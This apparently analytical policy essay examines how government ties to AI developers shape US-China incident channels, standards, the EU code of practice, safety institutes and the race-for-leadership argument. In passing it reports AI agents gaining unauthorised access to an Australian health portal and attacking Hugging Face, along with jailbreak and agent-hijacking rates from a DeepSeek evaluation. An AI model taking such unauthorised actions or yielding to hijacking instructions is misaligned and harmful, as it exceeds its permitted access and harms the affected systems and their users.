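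The White House announced the result of the summit on 25 September, and China's State Council published its version the next day. Both texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), establish a continuing dialogue and a channel for incidents, but the American version uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". More seriously, neither quoted passage defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

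#### Shenzhen and after

Bessent raised expectations for the next meeting in a speech on 10 November. He said the two governments expected to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would cover testing methods but would not give either country's testers access to the other's models.

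On 16 November the Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including computing power that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He added that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that he wanted American developers to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

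The evidence for the agreement is Bessent's statement. No written statement released after the talks includes it, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention limits on military systems. The Czech outlet also asks whether a commander could approve an operation as a whole or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

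This understanding covers many more decisions than the nuclear one of 2024 but is much vaguer. It also depends more on companies, since armed forces buy AI models from them. A contractual ban on lethal autonomous warfare, such as the one Anthropic refused to drop for the Pentagon, would have given the promise some support outside the government.

After the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But at the summit he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two presidents were expected to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Public reports up to early December do not show whether the incident channel is working.

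### Who can promise that developers will report

The channel is also the best argument for national ties. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country warns the other. Without domestic reporting, Washington could promise to warn Beijing but not hear of an incident until the press reported it.

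Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. This happened between allies in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A government would need more authority to apply Triolo's threshold, because outsiders will notice a closed hospital, but only the developer may know that an agent entered a foreign system and left without doing damage.

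So the argument is sound, but it justifies only one of the five kinds of tie. A duty to report failures is an ordinary legal duty, like an airline's duty to report accidents. To impose it, a government needs jurisdiction over the developer, but it doesn't need to buy the developer's products, own its shares or control its releases. Owning shares could even discourage officials from warning a rival about a failure, because the warning might lower the value of a public investment.

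Every government has jurisdiction over the developers based in its country, but few have fully used it to collect reports of safety incidents. California has required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, but the reports go to the state government, not to the federal officials who would use a channel to Beijing. China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025. That duty would cover an AI agent's attack on a power company but probably not a model that deceived its testers.

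The US federal government has relied on companies' promises. Six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September, and officials met them in early December to discuss how to carry it out. According to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for technical controls by the end of January 2027. Auditors might find incidents that a company would rather not disclose, but the reported commitments do not include a duty to tell the government about them.

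Governments also need officials who can understand a report. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that an endorsement by leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models and define thresholds. In October Trump created a unit to coordinate federal work on AI and put it under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026). If this unit also handled incidents, the officials responsible for staying ahead of China would decide whether to warn it.

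Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing arrangement modelled partly on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. They believe such talks last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. A reporting duty would make the talks more useful to both sides than a state shareholding or a patriotic mission would, because it would give each government information to share.

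Testing and research depend much less on state authority. American developers gave British testers access although no law required it, and academics have needed only their governments' permission to publish together. Verification, like incident reporting, depends more on state authority, because no developer can promise on its country's behalf that inspectors can enter every data centre.

### Company ties and distrust between governments

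Distrust between Washington and Beijing explains the failure of the May 2024 Geneva talks better than company ties do. American developers had much looser ties to their government then than they do now, and the Chinese delegation complained about export controls. Since then, the ties have grown closer and the two governments have talked more. This does not show that closer ties help, because Mythos gave Washington a reason both to tighten its hold on developers and to talk to China.

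Comparing Britain with China separates the two causes better. American developers have the same contracts and obey the same laws whoever asks to test their models, yet British government testers have had early access and Chinese ones have no comparable arrangement. The ties alone cannot explain that difference. American and Chinese academics live under the same rival governments as the developers, but they went on writing safety papers together. Their looser ties may be the reason, although their work is also less sensitive and less valuable to a competitor.

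The harm that national ties cause by themselves is easiest to see where governments have little distrust of each other. The June 2026 order shut out the foreign staff of Britain's institute, although nobody had accused them of misusing Fable 5. With China, governments already distrust each other, and ties mostly extend that distrust to companies and their customers, as Anthropic's ownership rule did.

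Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He said, VOA reports, that this was because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. China's position would be the same whoever owned or paid the developers. If both governments sold their shares and cancelled their military contracts, Beijing would still resent the chip controls and Washington would still worry about copying. Sharing warnings might become somewhat easier, because fewer flaws in commercial models would be military secrets.

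## Whether national ties split standards and institutions

Countries have different rules for almost everything that crosses their borders, and most trade continues despite them. Carmakers put the steering wheel on the right for Japan, and drug companies apply to several regulators for approval of the same pill. These differences cost money, but they also let each country follow its own voters and learn from other countries' mistakes. Different AI laws in Brussels, Washington and Beijing are therefore not proof of harmful fragmentation.

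Three tests help to tell the harmful kind from ordinary variety:

1. Do the rules conflict, so that a developer can obey one only by breaking another?
2. Do countries accept one another's test results?
3. Can one developer satisfy all the regimes at once?

A developer can fail the third test even where no rules conflict. The combined paperwork may cost more than a small company can afford, or a country may exclude a developer whatever it does. US agencies aren't allowed to use DeepSeek's models, for example, and DeepSeek can't lift that ban by making its models safer.

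That ban is also evidence about whether national ties cause standards to split, because it depends on who made the model. Governments usually adopt such rules because of the maker's ties to a state. Most safety rules depend on what a model can do, and governments could disagree about those even if no developer had national ties.

### Technical standards

Technical standards have split the least. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, set up a joint committee on AI in 2017, and the American and Chinese standards bodies both belong. In December 2023 the committee published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible for risks and what records to keep. China adopted it as a national standard the next year, and Anthropic obtained certification under it in January 2025.

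The standard has succeeded partly because it requires so little. An auditor who certifies a company under ISO/IEC 42001 examines its procedures, so a foreign government cannot learn from the certificate whether the company's models would help someone make a weapon.

The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing more demanding standards for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. A company that follows them will be legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act they cover. ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough because it deals with risks to an organisation's own aims, while the Act protects people's health, safety and rights. The European bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and their draft on quality management went out for public comment only that October. A company can follow both sets of standards, so they don't conflict. They also matter less for frontier models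 than for risky uses of AI, such as hiring.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in 2023 and has shown how it corresponds to ISO's guidance. The US government's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. This makes the framework narrower but not incompatible with the others, since a company may still consider those subjects.

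The clearest conflict is over political content. Before a generative AI service opens to the Chinese public, the provider has to check its answers against a list of prohibitions, which includes content that undermines state power or "core socialist values". In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a version of the requirements that called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and required at least 90 per cent of sampled answers to be acceptable. American government testers have treated repeating misleading Communist Party narratives as a fault, so an answer about Taiwan that meets the Chinese requirements could fail an American test. A developer that runs its model as an online service can use different filters in each country, but one that publishes its weights, as DeepSeek does, releases the same model everywhere.

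National ties did not cause this conflict. China censored search engines and social media long before DeepSeek existed, and its rules apply to any company, Chinese or foreign, that offers such a service to the Chinese public.

### The European code of practice

The biggest legal difference is between the EU, which has binding rules for frontier models, and the US federal government, which has relied mostly on voluntary ones. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks) began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Independent experts wrote a code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and, for the most advanced models only, safety and security. Companies that sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse must still comply and show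 it in some other way.

Kroet (2025) counted some 26 companies among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. By September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 that had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI had signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No Chinese developer was on the list.

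American developers thus ended up on different sides, which is hard to explain by national ties because they share a home government. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. Washington would be unlikely to make that complaint on behalf of another country's companies, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still signed.

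National ties are a more plausible reason for the Chinese developers' absence. They also stayed out of a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). An article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), describes a dilemma for developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. If they sign to expand in Europe, Beijing might restrict the export of their model weights. If they don't, they face case-by-case scrutiny and lose their say in how the rules develop. This is a commentator's analysis, not the companies' own explanation. A developer with few paying customers in Europe might also think signing isn't worth the trouble.

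The Act applies to Chinese developers whether or not they sign. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China were among those contacted, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

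The American developer OpenAI notified the EU under the Act of its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The United States had no comparable federal reporting duty for AI developers. A foreign regulator can therefore learn of a failure without help from the developer's own government, if the developer wants to sell in the regulator's market. In this case, the difference between the two legal systems made a public authority more likely to learn of the incident.

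### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding.

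The headline of Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) gives the usual contrast with Europe. It is right about enforcement, but the two texts ask companies to do much the same things. The accord, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes it, calls for four layers of control. The EU code makes companies assign four responsibilities for serious risks, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses. They correspond roughly as follows:

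| Task | White House accord | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Managing the risks | Internal controls during training and deployment | Risk ownership, with support and monitoring |
| Checking the controls from inside | A separate internal team | Risk assurance |
| Checking them from outside | An independent auditor or evaluator | Risk assurance, with outside help where appropriate |
| Supervising the whole | An independent committee of the board | Risk oversight |

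A developer could use one internal structure for both the American and European regimes. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already explained in July how its safety work fits the European code. At least for a large company, then, the two regimes pass the third test.

They do less well on the second. Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed, at their December meeting with officials, to aim for a first meeting of these committees by 31 January 2027. A European regulator could accept an American audit as evidence, but it would first have to know what the auditor had checked.

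Secrecy makes this harder. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that in August the US government was withholding its rules for frontier models from the public, which annoyed smaller developers. Unless the EU can read an American test, it cannot judge whether the test is as strict as its own. Governments have security reasons for hiding some questions, since a published test of weapons knowledge could teach people about weapons, but they can still share those questions with an ally's testers.

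The legal gap may narrow. Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's AI task force, said in October it was considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk (2026), an American site that covers government technology. The task force's recommendations are due around the beginning of February 2027.

The United States and Europe would probably have made different AI laws even if developers had looser ties to Washington. The EU regulated chemicals, food and personal data more strictly than the United States long before it turned to AI. American developers may have widened the gap by appealing to rivalry with China, but companies without government contracts can make the same appeal.

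### The network of safety institutes

Test results are most likely to cross borders through the international network of safety institutes, founded in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China launched its own counterpart to the institutes in February 2025 but is not a member of the network.

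The word "safety" has since become rarer in the names of these institutions. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to put more emphasis on crime and national security. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

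The network's technical work has become more concrete, which suggests that this is not a retreat. In February 2026 it published a list of agreed practices and open questions on evaluation, introduced in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Its first full guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to choose a benchmark, bring out a model's full abilities, and make results comparable by controlling the model's settings and the scoring.

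When the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried testing the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in 2024, they found that small differences in method could change the results. Without a common method, two governments could disagree about a model's dangers only because they had asked it questions in different ways. The guide makes agreement easier, though it doesn't oblige any member to accept another's findings.

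The United States also has aims of its own in the network. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), American participation is meant to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Chinese testers could still use the guide, since a formula for scoring a test works the same in any country, but Beijing would find it awkward to endorse a guide co-written by a government that describes the work this way.

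The renamings reflected governments' decisions about what their testers should do, and there is no sign that contracts with developers or shares in them played a part. China's absence also stems from relations between governments, and it predates the American orders, requests and equity talks of 2026.

### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI has also tested a rival country's products without that country's involvement. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with three from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss) and one from Anthropic (Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others that it had built with universities and other federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

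| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
| Ability | The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance |
| Hijacking of agents | Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaks | With a common technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models |
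| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives |

There are good reasons to take the security findings seriously, because CAISI named the models it tested and anyone can run the public benchmarks on DeepSeek's published weights. Earlier private tests had similar results. In January 2025 researchers at Cisco, an American network equipment company, reported that R1 had blocked none of the 50 harmful prompts they tried. Weak safeguards were not unique to Chinese models, however, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had let through 96 per cent of the same prompts.

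Outsiders also have reasons to doubt CAISI's evaluation. They can't repeat its private tests, and the cost comparison depends on which American model the testers picked. The evaluation measured how often models repeat Chinese official narratives but reported no similar score for American official narratives.

The way the evaluation was published did more damage. The AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the result as a contest between American and "adversary AI". He said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". That conclusion does not follow from the test, which showed that DeepSeek's models were easier to misuse than four American ones. To Indonesia's government, both countries' models are foreign, and an order from Lutnick's own department could switch off the American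 ones.

In this case national ties do make it harder for countries to accept one another's results. CAISI is the American AI industry's main contact in government and has the task of helping secure American leadership. Its staff may have done careful and honest work, but a foreign reader cannot know whether the department would have published a result that favoured DeepSeek. If Washington also owned shares in OpenAI, the doubt would be greater. If Singapore's institute repeated the evaluation, its result would carry more weight abroad, because Singapore has no developer competing with DeepSeek at the frontier.

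### Declarations, the UN and Shanghai

Governments also disagree about where to discuss AI at all. By the end of 2026 they could choose among several declarations and bodies:

| Text or body | Participants | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Paris declaration, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China, France and India | Not binding; the US and the UK refused to sign |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Includes both the US and China | Not binding |
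| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Appointed in February 2026 over American opposition |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN members | Sessions set for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries | Founding agreement signed in July 2026; seat in Shanghai |
| San Francisco Declaration | The US and nine partners | Signed in November 2026 |

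Britain and the United States gave different reasons for refusing to sign the Paris summit statement. The British government thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and said too little about national security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The split didn't follow developers' national ties, since China signed and Britain, which has no independent frontier developer, did not.

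A year later in New Delhi, the disagreement had faded, at least in the declaration. It stressed voluntary, industry-led measures and policies that enable innovation, which suited the Trump administration, according to MeriTalk. The first declaration in the series, signed at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, had focused on safety. More governments could agree to the New Delhi text because it required less of them, much as with ISO/IEC 42001.

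The General Assembly created the UN's two bodies by a resolution in August 2025. The panel summarises research and cannot make rules, and its mandate excludes military AI. The United States nevertheless called the panel an overreach and voted against appointing its members. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2.

China has a more ambitious project. In July 2025 it proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization as a "useful supplement" to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that no country announced it would join until the treaty signing a year later. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries. UN Secretary-General António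 Guterres attended the ceremony, although Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that the organisation is outside the UN system.

According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the organisation is to promote cooperation and the safe, fair development of AI. These general aims conflict with no other body's rules, and a country can belong to several bodies. The danger would arise if the organisation began to approve models or write its own standards. None of the founders named in these reports belongs to the network of safety institutes, so the organisation's members might then accept tests that the network's members rejected.

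The American alternative is narrower. The San Francisco Declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI's supply chains, from minerals to chips. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists the partners as the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Asked about it, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings. The State Department had said at Pax Silica's launch that it wasn't meant to isolate any one country.

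The two powers would probably have competed for influence over such bodies regardless of who owned or paid the AI companies, as they did over 5G networks. Pax Silica comes closest to an exception, because it protects the inputs that the United States and its partners can use to influence developers elsewhere.

### Sovereign AI and American exports

Many other countries have responded to their dependence on American and Chinese companies with "sovereign AI" programmes, which try to secure models, data and computing power that a foreign government cannot take away. Virkkunen told TVN24 that Europe's most important task was to speed up work on its own base models, so that it would not depend on American or Chinese ones.

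The American order of June 2026 was a strong argument for such programmes. Huxiu reports that French President Emmanuel Macron warned Trump and the heads of the AI companies at the G7 that an American power to switch off models overnight would hurt the companies as well as their European customers. But the programmes began before the order, and South Korea chose five teams to build a national model in August 2025. Governments also want the jobs and profits from AI, and models that work well in their own languages.

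Sovereign programmes increase the number of developers tied to one nation, and some set rules about where a model comes from. In January 2026 South Korea dropped the internet company Naver's team from its programme because the team had reused a component of Alibaba's Qwen model. The rule was meant to protect independence, and the component's safety was not at issue. If many countries adopted such rules, a developer could meet every safety standard and still be denied public money and contracts abroad.

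The US government has responded to interest in sovereign AI by promoting exports of American AI. The AI Action Plan proposed exporting the full American "stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to any country willing to join an American AI alliance, and warned that buyers would otherwise turn to rivals. A July 2025 executive order asked groups of companies to propose complete packages, which the government would help finance. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's foreign ministry, likewise refers to building AI on "trusted collaboration" and to rules that favour innovation.

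These packages could reduce fragmentation among the countries that buy them, because their hospitals and ministries would use the same models and security standards. They would also make it costly to change suppliers. A buyer with American chips, models and standards would have a strong interest in accepting American test results, even if it distrusted the testers, and a buyer of Chinese systems would have a similar interest in accepting Chinese results. Developers' ties to their governments would be a direct cause of this split between buyers, since each government chooses the packages, helps to pay for them and decides who may have them.

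Some European companies are gaining some independence at lower cost by using Chinese models. According to Huxiu, Siemens is putting Qwen into its software for managing products, and an Estonian company, Floxy, cut its costs by about 92 per cent when it moved to a DeepSeek model. Customers can run such models on their own computers, so neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off the copies they already have. They still depend on the developer for new versions, which Beijing could stop it from releasing abroad.

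## The argument that national leadership makes AI safer

One reply to the argument for concern is that a national lead makes the world safer. In full, this reply has four premises:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI soon, whatever any one country does.
2. A leader can spend part of its lead on safety and still finish first.
3. Only a state can protect AI models from theft by other states and make every developer in the country follow the rules.
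4. Some states would use the power better than others.

Supporters of this argument conclude that the better states should lead and that their governments should have close ties to AI developers. The premise about theft and rules justifies those ties. Without it, the argument would only support having a careful company in the lead.

### Amodei, Aschenbrenner and American policy

Dario Amodei made the best-known version of the argument in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of AI chips, slow its rivals' access to them and use AI to gain "robust military superiority". The coalition would share the benefits with countries that supported it. He called this strategy an "entente" and hoped it would lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

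Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a blunter case that June in *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost all mental work) to give its owner a military advantage comparable only to nuclear weapons. He wanted the American government to lead the effort to build it, protect that work from Chinese spies, and stay far enough ahead to have time for safety work.

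Later that year a congressional commission on China recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), the idea had little influence on policy at the time because most of Washington wanted a general technological advantage over China rather than a race to superintelligence.

The Trump administration agrees with Amodei and Aschenbrenner about who should lead, but for a different reason. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan recommends research into controlling AI systems, but it treats the lead as an end in itself and does not propose giving up any of it for safety. Trump expressed the same view in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*).

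In May 2026 Anthropic described two possible situations in 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead and one in which China is close behind. The company thought such a close contest would be destabilising. To secure the lead, it wanted tighter chip controls, action against the copying of American models and faster adoption of AI in democracies.

### Whether someone will build it anyway

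The first premise looks stronger now than it did in 2024. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

But very few countries could build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think it would take a rich state with its own AI companies, data centres and access to chip factories, which means the United States with its allies and perhaps China. If two governments can decide whether to build superintelligence, it is inevitable only as long as each expects the other to go ahead.

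China may also be following the United States more than racing it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting a lag for about ten years while the country catches up in chips, and using slightly weaker AI in factories, robots and weapons in the meantime. Following is cheaper than leading because a follower can copy models, buy last year's training data at a discount and use methods others have already proved. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another's slipstream.

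ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States in AI, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it did not benefit from following American developers. The estimate builds on work by IFP, an American think tank, which found that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. IFP estimated that this should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that China makes up half of it by training on the answers of American models. The evidence is thin, as ChinaTalk admits, but if the estimate is even roughly right, American progress largely determines how fast AI advances in both countries. An American slowdown would then delay Chinese AI too, though by less.

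### How much safety a lead can buy

Suppose the leader finishes a dangerous model L months before its rival finishes an equally capable one. If the leader spends D months making the model safe before using it, and the rival takes no such precautions, the leader's remaining lead is L − D months.

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that two Chinese open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. With those two figures as L, the leader's position at the end of its safety work would be:

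| What happens | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months of safety work | 1 month ahead | 4 months ahead |
| 6 months of safety work | 2 months behind | 1 month ahead |
| 6 months of safety work, and the rival moves at half speed without a leader to follow | 1 month ahead | 4 months ahead |
| 3 months of safety work, but the rival steals the model at the start and can use it a month later | 2 months behind | 2 months behind |
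| No safety work | 4 months ahead, but no safer | 7 months ahead, but no safer |

The half speed is an assumption, chosen to show how much drafting matters.

The British figure covers one kind of task and two models that anyone can download, so it does not measure America's overall lead over China. Either country may also have stronger models it has not released. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of seven months across models, but it dated them by public release. ChinaTalk would add two months because American developers often hold back their best models for longer. Estimates based on chips instead of models give a larger lead. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years, which is more than IFP's estimate for a sixteenfold advantage. The same essay predicts that China will do better than the United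 States in manufacturing and other applications.

#### When the work takes longer than the lead

A country whose safety work takes longer than its lead in AI has to cut the work short or let its rival go first. The United States seems to be in this position. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In a sequel published on 30 November, he said the American lead over China was rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). By his figures, even one extra year would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too.

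Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the gap is much wider. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an international agreement. Astral Codex Ten argues instead that safety takes so little time that it will hardly affect the race. They disagree mostly about D. Tests and safeguards for today's models may take weeks, but nobody knows how long making superintelligence safe would take.

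American developers would lose less of their lead by slowing down than by stopping completely. If 16 times the computing power gives them a lead of 13 months, each doubling adds a little over three, so developers that gave up half their computing power would still have a computing lead of almost ten months. They could also keep building models but release them later. According to ChinaTalk, this would probably preserve the true gap, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to copy. But later releases would not prevent accidents before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

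A delay can also improve safety much less than its length suggests. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland's model suggests that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks the actual delay would be slightly longer.

#### When the leader doesn't spend the time

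A leader that does no safety work gets no safety from its lead and brings a dangerous model into the world several months sooner. Government policy could lead it to skip that work, but competition at home may be enough. Amodei wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that is seven months ahead of China and two months ahead of its nearest American competitor can spend only two months on safety work before that competitor catches up.

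A country can use its lead for safety only if all its leading developers slow down together. In late 2026, for example, Anthropic delayed its training run and paused the general release of new frontier models. During that time Google released the fourth of its Gemini 4 models, on 18 November, having released the first in mid-October. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is, concerns each team's own lead rather than a country's.

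### Theft and enforcement

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the results of the leader's work almost at once, however long the lead was. A careful leader is the most exposed to theft, because its finished model sits unused for longer during safety work. The damage may not last, since a stolen model does not provide the chips to build the next one.

Supporters of the argument are probably right that companies cannot stop a determined foreign intelligence service alone, and Anthropic does not promise to do so in its safety policy. Companies have made more progress against copying. Anthropic says early evidence shows that its new defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, according to ChinaTalk. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Both figures come from the companies, and a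 copier can still learn from what an AI agent visibly does, such as editing files and running tests.

State protection has its own weaknesses. Key information leaked from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme security could drive away talented researchers and concentrate the work in a few places that are easier to attack. They also see a dilemma, because a rival keeps up if its spies succeed and may turn to force if they fail.

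The case for enforcement is better. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using its new frontier models to help with research on future ones, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, and only a government can impose that on every American developer. But jurisdiction and a law are enough for this, as they are for incident reporting. A national lead isn't necessary either, since the European Union regulates frontier models even though its own developers trail.

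A state with the power to enforce safety rules may also use it badly or not at all. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, called the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, because the plan has no checks on the officials who could switch AI off. Freedom Bunker also reports his complaint that such rules favour companies with large legal teams.

### Which governments would use the power better

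Katzke and Futerman accept that a world dominated by a democratic America would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, but they doubt that America would stay democratic. An AI that could defeat any foreign army could also defeat domestic opponents. This would make a coup much easier for whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services. A race would increase the risk of a coup, since the work would be fast and secret.

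*Current Affairs*, a left-wing American magazine, rejects the division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, citing the American military's record under the current president. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that democracies need enough strength to defend themselves but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter.

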